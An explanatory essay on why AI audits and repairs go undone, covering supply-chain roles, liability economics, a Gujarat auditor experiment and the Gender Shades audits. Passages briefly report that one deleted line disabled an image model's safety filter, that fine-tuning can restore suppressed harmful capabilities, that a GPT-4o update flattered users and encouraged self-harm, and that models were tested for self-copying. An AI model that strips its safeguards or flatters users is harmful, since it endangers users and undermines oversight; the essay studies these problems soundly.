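# Getting AI audits, maintenance and repairs done: incentives, processes and liability

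## Who builds, maintains and uses AI systems, and why checking and repair go undone

An AI system is software built around a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer has adjusted using example data until they turn an input, such as a question or a scan, into a useful output. Like all software, AI systems have flaws. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that breaches a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, such as code that lets an intruder in or a tendency to give worse answers about one group of people. A flaw that an attacker could exploit is a vulnerability. In an audit, someone carries out a structured check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports the result. Remediation is all the work from confirming a flaw to removing its danger in the systems people use.

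Engineers know how to do a lot of the work of checking and repairing AI systems, but much of it still goes undone. One explanation comes from the economics of computer security. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reported that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems fail most readily when the person guarding them is not the one harmed when they fail. AI systems fit that description well because many people often handle them before they reach those they affect. Some of their flaws also have no clean repair.

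### From developer to deployer

A developer is the organisation or person that first creates and releases a model, dataset or program. A maintainer, paid or unpaid, accepts changes to a released project and issues new versions. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face are sites where others download code, models and datasets. An integrator builds other people's models or code into a product and supplies it, and a deployer puts the system to use. Upstream means towards the source of a component, and downstream means towards its users.

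One company may hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Libraries, reusable packages of code for building and running models, sit between the model and the product. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), large firms support the main libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, partly to gain influence over the market, and they benefit from improvements that outsiders contribute.

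According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while users know how they use the models but may never learn about the failures. No single party controls the whole chain from development to use, so placing every duty on one party would make it answer for things it could neither see nor change.

How much a downstream party can see and change depends on what the developer released, and the word "open" can describe different kinds of release. Open-source software comes with its source code, which anyone may read, use, modify and share. A user who finds a bug can find and fix the faulty code and send the change to the maintainers, or start a separate version of the project if they refuse it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code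 are public. An open dataset is training data that anyone can download.

Weights are enough to run a model and to fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples), but not to find out why it misbehaves. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders who have only the weights can only guess. They also cannot rebuild the model on better data, so a deployer who discovers a deep flaw may have to ask the developer for help, much as a customer of a closed product would, and the developer does not have to give it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation relying on someone else's weights has no guarantee of improved versions and can end up in a "dead end". The US cybersecurity agency CISA argues in *With Open Source Artificial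 Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* that developers who publish weights without the data take on a responsibility for making the outputs safe, because users have limited ability to do so themselves.

### Finding, confirming, fixing, installing

Dealing with a flaw involves at least four jobs: finding it, confirming it, designing and releasing a fix, and installing that fix on the machines where the flaw can do harm. Security teams call the second job triage, which means checking whether the report is right, how severe the flaw is and who must act.

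*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out who does what. A finder discovers the flaw and a reporter, often the same person, passes it on. The vendor, or a coordinator acting between the parties, validates the report and ranks it against others. The vendor then prepares the patch, and the deployer alone is responsible for installing it. Nobody upstream can install it for them, so the flaw stays unpatched if the deployer never hears of the fix.

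Finding vulnerable AI models can get far ahead of fixing or replacing them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged as vulnerable, many because their file format can run hidden code on the computer that loads them. A search of GitHub showed that 3,757 of these models, or 22%, were still named in at least one project, with over 21,000 references across more than 5,000 code repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned 419 further models from flagged ones. One text classifier with 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 repositories and 82 public applications.

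These counts measure exposure, not attacks. A flagged file does little harm if nobody loads it, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove malice. But when the researchers examined how Python programs used the models, they found no recurring pattern of code checking where a model came from or cleaning it before loading. Public, large-scale scanning had found the suspect files, but the remaining work fell to thousands of strangers.

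### What fixing a model involves

Some flaws in AI systems are ordinary software bugs that a code patch removes. If a library runs any instructions in a model file, its maintainers can change it to stop doing so. The patch is small, and anyone can test whether it works.

A flaw in the model's own behaviour is harder to fix. The easiest response is to add a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous inputs before they reach the model or bad outputs before they reach the user, but this leaves the flaw in place. That may be acceptable when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because users have no access to the filter. When the weights are public, anyone running the model can switch the filter off. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that deleting one line of code removed the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, a widely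 used image generator.

The remaining option is to change the weights by retraining. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security and legal experts, that retraining can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work and may not be feasible. They therefore expected organisations to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and limit the damage instead of fixing the vulnerabilities.

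Even a completed retraining may not remove the flaw. Most retraining is fine-tuning, which seems to change models only superficially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Instead, it adds a thin "wrapper" that hides the old capability, and a little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the capability back. This can happen unintentionally. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe as released. An integrator who adapts a repaired model to a new task may therefore undo the repair without noticing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch that needs no retraining,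 notes that organisations reusing such adapted models must decide whether to deploy, block or patch them with incomplete information about how the supplier made them.

Retraining a model from scratch on data with the harmful material removed is a deeper repair, but results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has sharply cut what models know about some biological dangers, and that one such filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training that followed. Another team found its filter ineffective on one of OpenAI's models. Filtering out a whole technical field seems to last better than filtering for a general tendency such as toxicity, and many reported flaws are tendencies. Retraining also requires the original data, or something like it, and a large budget. Seger and colleagues estimate that the computing for the largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 open-weight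 model from Meta, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million.

When a developer repairs a model that runs only on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A hosting platform can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies already on other people's machines keep working. Their owners may not know that a new version exists, and some have a reason to avoid it. Seger and colleagues observe that safety updates to a model often remove abilities,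 whereas ordinary software updates usually make a program better for its user.

### Permission to inspect

One long-standing argument holds that openness solves the problem by itself. The programmer Eric Raymond gave it its best-known form in *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond reasoned that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly recognise almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He named this Linus's Law, after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has made a similar case for open-weight models, and Nobel and colleagues accept part of it, since researchers anywhere can probe such a model for weaknesses and publish what they find.

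In April 2014, a serious flaw called Heartbleed was disclosed in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts internet traffic. It cast doubt on the argument that open-source code is safer because anyone can read it. Within days, the Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin replied to defenders of open source in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014). He argued that people have to actually look at the code, with proper tools and with security training, which most programmers lack. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, conceded that "the eyeballs weren't really looking," as Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* reports. In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the programmer Jeff Atwood distinguishes people who use the code from people who develop it. He also quotes the security specialist John Viega's worry that believing many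 people have inspected the software mostly makes users trust it more.

Raymond's essay is more careful than the slogan. Its inspectors care enough about the program to learn how it works, and Torvalds kept them "constantly stimulated and rewarded" with daily releases and a share of the credit. The argument depends on that motivation. The essay also records Torvalds's correction that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it. So Linus's Law may well hold for a project full of keen co-developers, but it gives no grounds for expecting the same of a library that thousands of companies use and nobody enjoys reading, because permission to inspect code doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. People who inspect an open-weight model without its training data may also be unable to repair the flaws they find.

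### The sum that each firm does

Suppose a hundred firms deploy the same open model, which has a flaw that gives each firm a 5% chance of losing $50,000. Checking and fixing the model would cost $220,000 once, and every firm could then use the repaired version. The firms' expected losses total $250,000, which is more than the repair would cost, but each firm's own expected loss is only $2,500, so none has a financial motive to pay for the repair alone.

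Each firm's expected loss is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. For all hundred firms that is $250,000, so a $220,000 repair is worth making. But a firm that paid for it alone would spend $220,000 to save $2,500. Each firm does better to wait for another to pay, which economists call free riding. The firms could set up a fund at $2,200 apiece, but any one of them would do better still by staying out, since nobody can stop it from downloading the repaired model. If 13 firms stay out, the other 87 would sensibly pay at most $217,500, which is less than the repair costs, so it doesn't happen.

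*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, models the general case. Let P(x) be the chance that a system works when its users put in total effort x, with each further unit of effort helping less than the one before. Each of n identical users gains v if the system works and bears a cost c per unit of effort. A user acting alone stops adding effort when v × P′(x) = c, where P′(x) is the improvement from one more unit. The group does best when n × v × P′(x) = c, which requires more effort. Because the first equation does not include n, adding users makes the repair more valuable to the group but does not lead anyone to do more work. This is a problem for the idea that popular software gets inspected because it is popular.

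Now suppose that 80% of each loss falls on outsiders, such as patients or job applicants. Each firm's own expected loss drops to $500, and the hundred firms' combined loss drops to $50,000. The repair would still prevent $250,000 of harm for $220,000. Yet even if all hundred firms had joined a repair fund in good faith, they would refuse to pay, because they would be spending $220,000 to save themselves $50,000. Better cooperation among the firms cannot solve this. Someone has to change how much they stand to lose or how much the repair costs them.

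Liability can make whoever could have prevented outsiders' losses pay for them. Its two main forms are negligence and strict product liability. Under negligence, a party is liable if the injured person shows that it owed them reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the producer of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, even if the producer took every sensible precaution.

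If the law makes all hundred firms compensate outsiders, their joint stake returns to $250,000 and a fund makes sense again, though each firm still hopes the others will pay for it. If the law places the whole $250,000 on the developer, only the developer has reason to spend $220,000. Varian shows that where reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the efficient penalty falls on the party who can prevent the failure at the lowest cost, the "least-cost avoider". This result doesn't hold where reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. In that case, strict liability on one party gives the others no reason to take care, because they will be compensated anyway, and a negligence rule that sets a standard for everyone works better. An AI supply chain often resembles this second case, because even a good patch from the maintainers protects nobody if the integrator never passes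 it on.

With $220,000 to spend and $250,000 at stake, the developer also loses its incentive if fewer than 88% of the losses turn into paid claims. Musser and colleagues found that American courts almost never reach a clear ruling on liability for security failings. Some evidence suggests that liability works when companies actually have to pay. Anderson and Moore compare American banks, which generally had to refund disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating, with British banks, which could usually blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. Much else differed between the two banking systems, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

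A legal mandate to check and repair replaces the uncertain claim with a fine. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $2.2 million to outweigh the $220,000 cost of complying. Who has the duty also matters. If each of the hundred firms checked the same model separately, they would together spend $22 million to prevent $250,000 of harm.

A subsidy doesn't have to cover the whole cost of a repair. If the firms pool their $50,000 and the government adds $170,000, the repair gets made and outsiders avoid $200,000 of expected loss.

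Buyers can also get sellers to pay for audits without a law. A hospital group whose contract would bring a seller $300,000 in profit can refuse to sign until it sees an audit, which gives the seller a strong reason to pay for one. Buyers seldom use this power, because they cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson and Moore borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof, who imagined a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will not pay $2,000, so the owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls towards $1,000. The software market works the same way, so a seller who pays for checks that no buyer can verify will not recover the money.

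### A clinic, a library and eight months

The law's role is easiest to follow through an example. A company trains a model to assess medical notes and releases its weights for free. Volunteers maintain the open-source library that most people use to run it. One platform hosts both the weights and the library. An integrator combines them in a triage product, which sorts patients by urgency, and sells it to a clinic. The clinic uses it to decide who sees a doctor first.

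A researcher discovers that the library silently cuts off the end of long notes, and the model gives the shortened text a firm rating without warning that anything is missing. The researcher writes to the company and posts a report on the library's public bug tracker. A volunteer confirms the bug within a week, but then nothing happens for eight months. Then a patient arrives whose most alarming symptom appears in the last lines of a long note. The product rates the case as routine, and the patient waits for hours and suffers serious harm.

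All five parties could have acted in those months. The volunteers could have patched the library. The company could have retrained the model or, much more quickly, published a warning. The platform could have put a notice on both download pages. The integrator could have read the fault list or tested its product on long notes before selling it, and the clinic could have asked a nurse to review the low ratings. Of the five, only the integrator was earning money from the software, and the patient dealt only with the clinic.

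## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment on pollution inspections in Gujarat

Suppose the clinic had asked the integrator for an audit before buying the triage product. The integrator would have chosen and paid the auditor. An auditor who tested the product on long notes and found that it cut them short would have lost the integrator a sale, and might not have been hired again. This conflict of interest arises wherever a company hires its own inspector. The best evidence on how to remove it comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers changed who chose and paid the factories' auditors, then measured whether the auditors told the truth and whether the factories polluted less.

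### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat has about 5% of India's people, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

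The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. A factory that didn't file an audit could be closed and have its water and electricity cut off.

Many auditors were paid too little to have been taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 on average. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then tried and failed to have the courts abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never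 followed them up.

### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to file this kind of audit. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen factories came under new rules, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of what the auditor reported. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.

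The researchers also checked the auditors. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit. Auditors knew a check was possible, but in the first year the rules set no penalty for failing one.

In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the college readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged the results for water and for air separately, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so the bonus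 did not increase the total paid to auditors.

### What the auditors reported and what the factories did

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors did not expect a check. The clearest results are for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit, and put 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had, so auditors were apparently writing down narrow passes because this cost less than measuring.

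Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings met the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. So about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under the new rules still fell in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

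Audit firms reported more violations because the terms of the job changed, not because the new scheme attracted more honest firms. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty factories account for much of the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

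The regulator's records help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and they did not clean up. So better audits led to repairs mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

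Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of the lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the same factories received all three at once. Bonuses for accuracy began a year later, and reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the same time by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because they began at the same time for every factory under the new rules.

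The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and still invent the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency even with some checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price cannot afford the laboratory tests. A government that copied only the cheapest part, such as a rota of auditors, could not count on the same result.

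The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment also leaves open who should pay in the long run. A levy on the factories would probably work, as long as no factory's payment depended on what its auditor reported.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. The regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that required random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the study. J-PAL's press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, adds that the guidelines required checks on the auditors' work. 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, reports that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. It is unclear whether the gains will last, because Duflo and colleagues measured only two years. They note that the people who check the auditors could eventually start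 colluding with them.

### Auditors in finance, food and health

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared American audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields to see what AI auditing could borrow. These systems differ in who does the auditing. Public companies hire the accountants who audit their books. Farms that want an organic label need a certificate from an accredited private body, and children's toys must pass tests at an accredited laboratory. State agencies inspect nursing homes every year.

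Wherever the audited party chose and paid the auditor, the auditor had to hold some form of accreditation. Accreditation cannot be enough, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. Other studies that Raji and colleagues collected show the same tendency towards leniency. Car owners tend to avoid emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and stations with more chances to sell other services pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before.

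The evidence is mixed on whether making auditors rotate solves that last problem, because an auditor who leaves takes away hard-won knowledge of the client. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common.

In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms much as the colleges checked Gujarat's auditors. The energy company Enron had paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Enron's accounts had overstated profits by $1.5 billion. One study found that the board's inspections drove lower-quality auditors out of the market. The board also rewards repair by not publishing defects that an audit firm fixes within 12 months.

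Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or a central fund should pay them, and that an oversight board should set the rules. The results from Gujarat support this, though whoever runs the fund still has to decide what to pay for.

### Why a bounty for catching AI companies can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to show how paying auditors for each violation they catch could backfire in AI. The model has a government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The companies race to bring a new capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If an auditor catches a company skipping safety work, the company has to slow down.

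Each auditor first decides whether to be thorough or cheap. In the main example, a thorough auditor catches unsafe work 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money before any government support, because good tools and staff are expensive. A cheap auditor catches nothing and breaks even. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some always unsafe, and some safe only when the auditor is thorough.

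The government cannot tell the two kinds of auditor apart in advance, so it has to tie its payment to something it can observe. Under what Bova calls adversarial incentives, it pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Under "vigilant incentives" it pays every auditor, but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe work. With a payment of 1.2 units, auditors earn the following:

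| How the companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, cheap auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A thorough auditor scares these companies into working safely, so it catches nobody and collects no bounty. It loses 1 unit and switches to cheap auditing without the expensive tools, and the companies go back to unsafe work. A bigger bounty does not help, because an auditor that deters unsafe work still collects none of it. Under vigilant incentives the same auditor earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, while a cheap one lets unsafe work through and loses the payment. More generally, if cheap auditors catch nothing, the payment only has to exceed the difference in profit between cheap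 and thorough auditing.

Vigilant incentives solve only part of the problem. The top row shows that once companies are safe out of habit, a cheap auditor earns more than a thorough one, so standards can slip again. The incentives also work only if the government watches AI companies closely enough to find what auditors missed. The bounty fails partly because companies can see how good their auditor is. If they couldn't, some would take the risk and get caught, and thorough auditors would earn something.

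Whether auditing benefits society also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Bova's illustration for large language models assumes a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed gain from skipping safety. Under those assumptions, auditing would mostly slow down work that society wants done. Auditing becomes more worthwhile once the model includes large harms to outsiders, which companies do not expect to pay for.

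All of this is theory, with no data from real AI audits, but it fits what happened in Gujarat. Auditors there earned the same fee whatever they reported, and the bonus rewarded accuracy, so an auditor at a clean factory could earn the top rate.

### What a second auditor can check in an AI system

Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy because someone else could measure the same chimney's emissions with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. Auditors can check some properties of AI systems in a similar way. For example, two laboratories can run the same version of a model on the same test questions and compare error rates. If the developer keeps that version available, this may even be easier than checking a chimney, whose emissions vary from day to day.

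Many other properties have no agreed limit. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer that advertises "the fairest rates possible" and sets its prices with AI. An auditor finds that customers in some parts of town pay more, because the system learned from old data. A second auditor could confirm the price gap, but there is no agreed threshold for how big a gap is unfair. An auditor who wanted to please the insurer could choose a generous threshold rather than invent a reading as Gujarat's auditors did, and a repeat measurement would find nothing false.

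Tests for dangerous abilities have the same difficulty. Bova describes how METR, a non-profit research group, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves. The models could not complete the whole task but managed many of its steps, and without a set limit, nobody can say whether they passed.

Existing law can sometimes supply the missing limit. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. Training can also make auditors' judgements more consistent. In one study they cite, food inspectors assessing the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review improved consistency. Until AI auditors' judgements are similarly consistent, paying them for matching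 a second auditor would partly reward them for guessing what the other will say.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Auditing the most advanced AI systems takes rarer skills, and auditors need a long time to learn each company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year for complex work of this kind.

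An independent auditor also needs access to the system. Every audit scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas AI companies have often decided what outsiders may examine. One hiring-software vendor helped frame the questions its auditors asked, a problem that assigning auditors at random would not have fixed.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory by cutting off its electricity, and the factories most likely to lose it were the ones that cleaned up. Farley and Lansang found no universally accepted standards or mandates for AI audits, and want governments to require audits and oversee the auditors. Without a regulator willing to punish, a company that gets a bad result mainly risks embarrassment, and only if someone publishes the result. Publication has a mixed record in other fields. Raji and colleagues cite one study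 in which publishing food inspection results improved compliance, and others in which similar schemes had no effect.

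## Publishing the error rates of named companies: the Gender Shades audits

In early 2018 two researchers published the error rates of three commercial face-analysis services and named the companies that sold them. The companies had not asked for the audit, and no law required them to respond. Within seven months all three had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, the group for whom the old versions had been least accurate. A follow-up study measured the change, so this is one of the few voluntary AI audits whose effect can be examined with numbers.

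### Four groups of parliamentarians

The services guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Customers used them through an API, which lets one program send a picture to another and get an answer back. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, could therefore test the services much as a customer would, without seeing the models or their training data. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies they audited.

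The Gender Shades audit first needed a better benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. In a benchmark the US government released in 2015, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Misclassifying half of those women would lower a service's overall accuracy by just over two percentage points.

Their replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their members had a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The researchers compared darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new benchmark.

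Gender Shades tested gender classifiers from Microsoft and IBM because both companies had large market shares and offered public demonstrations. It also tested Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier work had found that face recognition systems tend to do better on people from the region where they were built. Google had no public gender classifier to test.

In April and May 2017, the three services correctly classified the gender of between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces. They misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women accounted for over 60% of each service's mistakes. A seller that reported only overall accuracy could have presented its service as good enough for everyone.

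Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin tones varied widely. The gap remained, and every South African portrait that Microsoft's service got wrong was of a darker-skinned woman.

### Notice, publication and a second test

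According to *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), the auditors sent each company its results privately and gave it time to respond before publishing the figures with the companies' names. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same benchmark on new versions of the companies' systems and on services from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

The private notice resembles coordinated disclosure in computer security, in which a researcher reports a flaw to those who can fix it and waits a set time before publishing. The notice gave the engineers a chance to confirm the errors before journalists asked about them. Because the companies were named, none of them could let customers assume the bad figures belonged to a competitor. The second test used the same photographs, so it could show whether the services had improved without relying on the companies' own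 announcements.

The table gives the share of darker-skinned women that each service misclassified.

| Service | Named in the first audit | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft's mistakes on the benchmark's roughly 270 darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to about 4. IBM's fell by half, but its new version still got roughly one in six of them wrong. Across all the faces, the three named companies cut their error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Microsoft said in a blog post that it had changed its training data and its testing, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine.

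### Did the publicity cause the repairs?

Amazon and Kairos serve as an informal control group. In 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women were about as high as the named companies' rates had been a year earlier. If the whole industry had been fixing this problem anyway, these two companies should have improved as well.

This is suggestive, but much weaker than the randomised evidence from Gujarat, because there were only five companies and the researchers picked them. Nobody had run the benchmark on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their services might have been improving from an even worse start. After its repair, IBM was only 5.5 points better than Kairos, which nobody had named. The follow-up does show that the companies could make the improvements, but the commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts that it doesn't prove the first audit caused them.

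The large fall in errors for darker-skinned women is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the errors had involved them, so any general improvement in the services would have shown up mainly in that group.

Even if the audit caused the repairs, fear of bad publicity may not have been the only reason. None of the three companies reported in its documentation how its gender classifier performed on existing benchmarks, and the companies may not have known how badly their classifiers did on darker-skinned women. The audit showed them where the errors were and gave them a way to measure progress. If ignorance was the main obstacle, a private letter might have been enough. All three companies received both the private notice and the publicity, so the follow-up cannot separate the effects of the two.

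Still, the companies had unusually favourable incentives to fix the errors. They sold their products under their own names, any customer could easily understand the mistakes, and a competitor could advertise a better score. Each company also controlled its own service, so it could replace the faulty version for every customer at once.

### A better score and a better service

The parliamentary portraits were an easy test because the subjects faced the camera in steady light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on everyday photographs. A company that knows which benchmark the auditors will use can also concentrate on improving its accuracy on similar pictures.

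*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) later tested Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers from eight countries. On an older benchmark of celebrities, all three services classified over 99% of faces correctly. On the cricketers, they misclassified at most 1.2% of the men, but among women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies, Microsoft misclassified 11.7%, Amazon 17.9% and Face++ 38.8%.

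Face++, which had reduced its error rate for darker-skinned women to 4.1% on the parliamentarians, misclassified more than a third of these cricketers. The original repair didn't carry over to everyone a customer might photograph, but the two figures come from different years and different groups of women, so they don't show that it failed or wore off. Microsoft's overall accuracy also dropped from 98% to 51% when Jaiswal and colleagues digitally added a face mask to each photograph.

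A good score can also help sell a product that has other problems. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that accuracy did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected people's faces.

One remedy is to keep testing, with new material. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in how it delivered job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits found that the discrimination continued. Gender Shades may have had its most lasting effect on this kind of repeated testing. Raji and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tests facial recognition products, did not measure differences between demographic groups in those tests until after the audit. Its 2019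 report did so. A government laboratory that tests every vendor can keep pressure on companies long after two academics have moved on to other work.

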